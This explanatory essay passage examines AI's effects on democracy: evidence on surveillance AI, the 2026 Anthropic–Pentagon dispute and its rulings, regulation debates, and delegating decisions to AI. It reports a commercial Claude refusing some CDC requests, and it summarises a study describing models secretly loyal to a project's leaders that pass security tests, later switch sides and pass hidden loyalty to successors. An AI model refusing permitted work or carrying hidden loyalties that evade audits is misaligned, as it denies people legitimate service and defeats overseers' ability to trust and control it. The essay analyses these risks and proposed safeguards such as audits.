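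It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places that buy facial recognition are the ones that expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues solved this problem by using local weather, such as thunder and rain, which affected whether people joined in when there were protests elsewhere in China. Protest-friendly weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and by half where agencies had also bought cameras. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies made no clear difference.

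The first estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The study also measures unrest through news reports, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive events. It covers local protests, which fall far short of revolution, and the researchers say that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI. But the technology they studied is far less capable than the AI of 2026.

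Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is early evidence that AI can replace some of the human enforcers on whom repression depends.

The study also found that within two years of its first security contract in a restless area, a firm had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and was three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts for repression funded innovation and gave firms valuable data, although economists have often argued that autocracy stifles innovation because rulers fear change and can seize a successful company. These benefits may not extend to frontier language models, which need a wide range of text and have less use for police video.

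*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which 36 countries sold surveillance AI to 136 countries. China made 250 of these sales and the United States 215.

China and the United States differed more in their customers. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, relative to its exports of other advanced technologies. The United States had no such bias. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, and their elections tended to get worse at the same time. Mature democracies showed neither pattern.

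These results do not show that the imports damaged democracy, because a government that is increasing its control may buy surveillance AI and weaken democratic institutions at the same time. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies bought surveillance AI more often than other countries did, averaging about 18 purchases each from all sellers, compared with between eight and nine for the others. The technology seems to do the most harm where courts and elections are already weak.

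The export study partly supports the case for democracies leading in AI. Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?* argues that political systems spread with the power of the states that practise them, as democracy did under Athens and again late in the Cold War. If China became the main supplier of advanced AI, autocrats elsewhere might stay in power more easily. But an American lead would prevent this only if American companies refused to sell those autocrats similar tools.

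### War, growth and bad information

Democracies may have come to dominate partly because they won wars. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam made the standard case in *Democracies at War* (2002), using wars since 1816.

| Type of government | Wars won as the attacker | Wars won as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 93% | 63% |
| Mixed | 58% | 40% |
| Dictatorship | 60% | 34% |

Reiter and Stam gave two reasons why democracies tend to win wars. Elected leaders fear losing office after a defeat, so they start only wars they expect to win. Soldiers from democracies also fight with more initiative. Reiter and Stam did not find that democracies won by producing more weapons or by coming to each other's aid.

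Michael Desch replied the same year that the type of government hardly matters. In many of the wars, he argued, the democracy was much stronger than its opponent and would have won anyway. In others it had help from dictatorships, as America and Britain did from the Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against Germany on land. Alexander Downes reanalysed the data in 2009, adding wars that ended in a draw and separating countries that joined a war later from those in it at the start. The democratic advantage was then no longer statistically significant.

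The claim that democracy itself wins wars is therefore weak. It is easier to argue that democracies have been rich and that rich countries win wars. Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% over 25 years. They attributed part of this gain to investment and schooling, but an automated economy would depend much less on schooling.

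Autocracies also tend to mislead themselves. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported imaginary harvests, the state took grain that the villages needed, and tens of millions of people starved. In a 2022 study, Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of night-time light and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, an autocracy whose economy grew by 3% would report about 4%.

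Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, argued that twentieth-century dictatorships failed partly because no central office could process enough information, and that AI could turn central control into an advantage. For example, a ruler could use satellites and sensors to estimate a harvest instead of relying on officials who may be too afraid to report it accurately.

*Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, disputes the view that AI could keep autocrats well informed. An AI system trained on what people say under censorship learns what they consider safe to say, so it may report that all is well. Both arguments can be right, because a camera can count trucks much better than it can measure loyalty. AI would probably help autocrats most with physical facts and least with judging their own popularity. It would also do little for a ruler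 who punished people for passing on its bad news.

### Which advantages could last

| Democratic advantage | Evidence that it mattered | Likely effect of very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers who show initiative | Disputed | Removed as machines take over the fighting |
| Educated and willing workers | Fairly strong | Kept under partial automation, removed under full automation |
| Accurate information | Fairly strong | Reduced for physical facts, mostly kept for public opinion |
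| Freedom to innovate | Fairly strong in general | Reversed for surveillance, uncertain elsewhere |
| Leaders who fear losing office | Disputed for wars | Kept if elections stay meaningful, but robotic wars cost fewer votes |
| Trusted alliances | Weak for past wars, stronger for chips | Kept for now |

Partial automation may strengthen workers' position for a while. When machines take over some jobs, employers often need more people for the rest, which is how wages could rise through two centuries of mechanisation. The danger to democracy grows as AI gets closer to being able to do nearly every job. Economists disagree about when that will happen and whether the change will be gradual.

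AI has so far made alliances a greater advantage. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea supply things that American AI companies cannot easily replace, and they cooperate partly because they trust American institutions to limit what a president can do. If those limits weakened, the allies would have less reason to depend on the United States, which could then lose part of its lead in compute.

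Some democratic strengths might become handicaps in AI competition. A government that has to persuade workers before it automates their jobs will adopt AI more slowly than one that does not have to, and privacy laws keep useful data from developers. A democracy in a close race would be tempted to remove these handicaps by consulting its citizens less often.

A lead over China would protect democracies from foreign domination, but it would not make an American government need its citizens' work or taxes again. Voters would have to demand the protections that might replace this dependence, such as shared ownership and legal limits on automated policing, while they still had enough bargaining power to get them. Slower development would give them more time to do this, but they would benefit only if they used it.

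## Checks and balances during a race

Voters can win new protections only while courts and legislatures can still restrain the government. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance tested both. These two uses of AI could greatly increase a government's power over its own citizens.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms of use allowed the agencies to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks with it, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous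 warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, an objection that a better model could remove. He objected to mass surveillance because AI makes possible things that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing laws, so a lawful use could still be dangerous.

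Both limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model it had delivered.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that all its AI contracts allow any lawful use. In his AI strategy he also applied the case for racing to the armed forces, arguing that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. Lin later noted that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential.

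Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Hegseth then formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Congress passed one of them in 2010 to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and the Pentagon's instructions had described those adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

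OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, so a competitor quickly took the business, as one had after Google's pledge in 2018. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said its contract and technical safeguards still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract required human control of weapons only where the law or Pentagon policy already did, and Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons outright. After public criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater".

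### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington, because different courts hear cases under the two laws.

| Government measure | Court | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by all federal agencies | San Francisco | Blocked, 27 August |
| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | San Francisco | Blocked, 27 August |
| Supply-chain designation under the 2010 law | San Francisco | Struck down, 27 August |
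| Supply-chain designation under a 2018 law | Washington | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. The official who wrote it warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but government lawyers later backed away from the idea that the company had secret access. The memo's remaining argument was that Anthropic could not be trusted, partly because it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days after writing the memo, the same official emailed Amodei about a possible contract and said they were "very close". Lin added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

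The appeals court in Washington gave the government much more latitude. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges refused in April to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation reasonable because a heavily restricted model might shut down during an operation. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

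The majority's fear has some basis. Anthropic cannot switch off a model it has delivered, but the way it trains the model can lead it to refuse a task. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. However, the Pentagon can test a model for such refusals before using it, and can reject a model that fails.

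Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, also objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the surviving designation kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts.

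The courts only partly restrained the government. MeriTalk reports that a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the ban on Claude in late March, about a month after Trump announced it. The final ruling there took another five months. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It could afford to fight, but a small company facing the same three-day deadline might well have given in.

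The dispute is weaker evidence about the race with China, because the government mostly cited military readiness during a war with Iran. It would probably have wanted unrestricted use of Claude even if every lab had slowed its research.

### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is democratic, since voters choose the president and nobody elected Amodei. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". A company also knows less than the Pentagon about a secret operation. The Pentagon's negotiator said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could call the company to request an exception to one of its limits, which would be a bad way to run an urgent operation.

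On the other side, a company that declines to sell something does not control the military, because the Pentagon can go to a competitor, as it did within hours. Anthropic offered to help with the move. Requiring that uses be "lawful" also offers limited protection when the executive is the first to judge what the law allows, often in secret, and when the relevant laws predate the technology.

These two positions are mostly compatible, because elected officials can choose their suppliers and suppliers can choose what to sell. They conflict over whether the government may punish a company for refusing, beyond canceling the contract. If it may, every AI company has a reason to stay quiet about military uses it considers dangerous, and the public loses one of its few sources of informed criticism.

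A company's voluntary limits are still a poor substitute for a law, because its leaders can change their minds and the limits no longer apply once the customer changes supplier. Congress is the obvious body to decide on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, since it can bind every supplier and the Pentagon at once.

Congress began to act in June, when Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A Senate committee approved the bill, but the full Senate had yet to pass it in mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). That month, senators from both parties also proposed that the Pentagon require more reporting from large AI contractors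 and write voluntary guidance for them (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). So eight months after the dispute became public, both refused uses were still as legal as before.

Meanwhile, the White House was dealing directly with the companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that they held secret talks in August about safety measures, and that lawmakers complained the administration's strategy was "ad-hoc". Secrecy can be sensible when the subject is a security flaw, but it also prevents Congress from overseeing the arrangement.

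### Power inside the winning country

A state-backed superintelligence project could strain these checks far more than a contract dispute. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend. Their reasoning starts from the same premise as the case for racing:

1. Superintelligence gives its holder enough power to defeat any other state.
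2. Whoever controls it inside the winning state holds that power too.
3. Police, courts and voters are weaker than a foreign superpower's armed forces, so they could not stop the controllers from using it at home.
4. A race makes this more likely, because the project has to be fast and secret, which keeps the public out.

The third step is the most open to question, because the Manhattan Project was fast and secret and gave American presidents a weapon that no foreign army could withstand, yet presidents still lose elections. But this precedent offers little reassurance about superintelligence, because nuclear weapons are nearly useless for governing a country. Nobody can use one to read citizens' messages, replace a disobedient ministry or arrest a judge. A superintelligence that could plan, persuade, hack and direct robots could help with all of these.

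The argument also depends on a small group controlling the system. If several companies, agencies and allied governments each held part of it, no single group could easily use it against the others. The danger therefore comes from concentration and secrecy as much as from speed. A project that answered only to the president would still be dangerous if it moved slowly, and real oversight would make it less dangerous even if it moved fast.

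### How a small group could seize power

Coups have always needed many helpers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three ways AI could let a few people seize power without that help, even in an established democracy.

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that one person. The replacement can look like ordinary modernisation until the first illegal order.
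- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project trains models to serve the project's own leaders while appearing to serve everyone. Military robots built on these models pass their security tests and change sides later. A model could even pass the hidden loyalty on to the successors it helps to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people get to use far better AI than anyone else has, perhaps for only a few months. They use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons until they can take power.

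A race could make each of these easier. The armed forces would have a reason to automate before they had tested their systems properly, and a lab would have a reason to keep its best model secret. A large lead over China would not prevent exclusive access if one American lab were equally far ahead of every other American institution.

Davidson and colleagues want companies to write rules against using AI in this way and build those rules into their models. They also want independent auditors to check models for secret loyalties, and several parties to have access to the strongest systems so that those parties can watch one another. They say governments should set out what officials may use AI for, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

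Some of these safeguards conflict with what the Pentagon demanded. A model that refuses illegal orders helps protect against a coup, but the appeals court treated a possible refusal during an operation as a security risk. One compromise would be to let the armed forces decide almost everything about foreign operations and build in refusals only for a short list of domestic acts, such as attacking a legislature or arresting candidates. Even then, someone would have to decide what the model should do if both sides in a constitutional crisis claimed to be the lawful government.

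Other safeguards would put a country at little disadvantage in the race. Auditors who check a model for hidden instructions from a company's chief executive can also find instructions planted by a Chinese spy. Strong security around the model weights prevents theft by both insiders and foreigners. But tight secrecy can also hide misconduct, so the auditors would need access.

The usual reply is that a Chinese victory would endanger democracy more. Amodei takes both dangers seriously. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He also argued that AI could make repression permanent, and concluded that the most powerful countries should be democracies.

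Racing could lower one risk to democracy and raise another. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it cuts the chance of Chinese domination from 10% to 5% but raises the chance that somebody seizes power in America from 2% to 4%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing reduces the combined risk by 3 percentage points. If it raises the chance of an American coup to 9% instead, it does more harm than good. Nobody knows the true figures. But safeguards against a coup reduce that risk without making Chinese domination much more likely, so someone who favours racing has good reason to want them too.

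### Whether safety rules cost security

Racing can also weaken democratic control in a more ordinary way, by persuading legislators that their country has to give up safety oversight to win. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He does not dispute that the race exists, but he questions whether deregulation would make a country safer and rejects three assumptions behind it.

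He first rejects the assumption that extra speed brings a lasting lead. He cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country that gave up its safeguards to get it has gained very little.

Abiri also denies that rules slow innovation much. Most of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. Abiri adds that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD.

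Finally, he disputes the assumption that a faster, unregulated industry makes the country safer overall. He argues that deregulation helps hostile states spread propaganda and break into computers in the near term, then makes biological weapons easier to build, and in the long run encourages companies to deploy AI that nobody can control.

The evidence for these points is uneven. A 2% gap on a set of tests may mean only that the tests have become too easy, and the American lead has averaged about seven months since 2023. The figures also don't measure compute, where the lead has been much more durable. But if copying keeps the lead in models short, the few weeks that a safety test takes are unlikely to decide the race.

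Environmental rules are a loose comparison, because they rarely stop a company from selling its main product. Research on privacy law is a closer comparison and less favourable to Abiri. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection regulation took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Most app developers are small, however, and a frontier lab that spends billions on a model can pay for an audit much more easily.

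Abiri's security argument is his strongest, because an attacker can use an unsafe American model as easily as a Chinese one. But it supports rules about dangerous capabilities, not regulation in general.

Opponents of regulation have a better case on deployment. Amodei, who wants binding rules for frontier models, worries in his essay that regulators will hold back what AI produces. American and European agencies typically take seven to eight years to approve a drug, and they could not handle a sudden surge in good ones. A country that invents more but approves its inventions slowly could fall behind a rival that uses weaker technology immediately. But Chinese companies have narrowed the gap even though they must pass a government security assessment before offering many of their chatbots to the public.

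Some rules therefore set a country back more than others. Suppose an outside test takes six weeks and American models are six months ahead. The test delays the public release by about a quarter of that lead, but the lab can keep training its next model in the meantime, so its research barely slows. A rule that makes the lab stop training would set the country back much more, as would one that applies to every hospital or factory that uses AI.

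### Overriding the states

Politicians have used the race to argue against both kinds of rule without distinguishing between them. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". A month later OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Abiri recounts that supporters said America would otherwise lose the race to China.

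The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Legislators mostly agreed that America should beat China, but they were still unwilling to suspend the states' power to regulate AI for a decade. That power remained a check in this case, despite prominent arguments about the race.

In December 2025 Trump pursued a similar aim by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a court may rule that a president cannot attach such conditions to the money. But a state that depends on the money may drop a bill before any court decides.

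There is a reasonable case for a single national standard. Fifty different sets of rules would burden a small company, and California can end up making policy for people who cannot vote there. Congress could solve this by passing a federal safety law that replaced the state laws. The 2025 ban would have removed the state laws without putting anything in their place.

The state laws most relevant to frontier AI also require fairly little of developers. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to disclose safety procedures or report serious incidents. These duties take some staff time and may embarrass a company, but they are unlikely to delay its progress by a month, so removing them would probably not affect the race with China.

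### Laws that arrive late

Even a legislature that wants to act may be too slow. In his June essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Congress can take four years to pass one law. In the same amount of time, Amodei wrote, AI went from barely producing a line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

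The defence bill was still unfinished eight months after the dispute with the Pentagon began, while Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match the best American ones. By this rough comparison, a rule that Congress starts writing for today's most advanced models may take effect when a rival, or anyone with a downloadable model, already has the same capability.

Amodei proposed mandatory outside tests for the largest models, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI research. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He also wanted limits on the state itself:

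- Courts or a legal panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons, or the weapons' training should make them respond to lawful oversight.
- The government should not use fully autonomous weapons against people inside the country.
- Agencies should lose the power to buy Americans' data from brokers and analyse it in bulk.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI as good as the government's.

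Critics object to this programme for much the same reasons they object to Amodei's later plan for pacing. David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, and advocates of a halt consider aircraft-style testing far too weak. Another objection is that legislation could repeat a problem Amodei admits in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where rules fixed in advance often took up most of the effort and missed the biggest risks. The problem would be harder to correct in law, because a bad law may last for decades, while a company can rewrite its policy in a month.

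The fight with the Pentagon raises a more serious worry, that a government that can block a model for safety reasons can also block one because its developer criticised the president. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Those protections would have to work against an administration that, in Lin's judgment, had used a national security law to punish a critic. The same problem arises with pacing and any licence to train large models, so slowing AI down is not automatically good for democracy.

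Congress can act quickly when its members are frightened. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the bank rescue of October 2008 became law 13 days after the Treasury proposed it. Both laws gave the executive broad new powers, and the government later relied on the Patriot Act to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. If legislators wait for an AI disaster, they may act quickly but hand over more power than they would have after a calmer debate. They could instead decide in advance which capabilities trigger which rules, so that they would not have to write new legislation for each new model.

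### Handing decisions to AI

If human institutions are too slow, one response is to let AI make more decisions. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (25 November 2026), Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and believe it should in many cases. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

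Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, from AI that governs society, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. All three companies compete for customers and public trust, so none of these statements is good evidence of what a company would do under pressure.

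A serious argument for delegating decisions to AI is that if an AI makes fewer fatal mistakes than a doctor or an air traffic controller, requiring a human to decide leads to more deaths. People already accept delegation for many narrow tasks, and they can take a task back if the system performs badly.

Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and governing is sound for driving, but it becomes less clear as tasks grow. An AI that recommends how to divide a hospital budget is completing a task, but if officials approve every recommendation, it is also governing to some extent. In a race, the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe can cause this without anyone choosing it. For example, the Pentagon could involve a person in every decision to fire but allow that person only three seconds to object.

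Two practical tests would be whether a person has the time and information to overrule the AI, and whether the institution could still do the work if it switched the AI off. A legislature could write both into law for courts, elections and the use of force, where mistakes are hardest to reverse. Meeting the second test would be expensive because agencies would have to keep trained staff they seldom needed. A government in a hurry would make those staff one of its first cuts.
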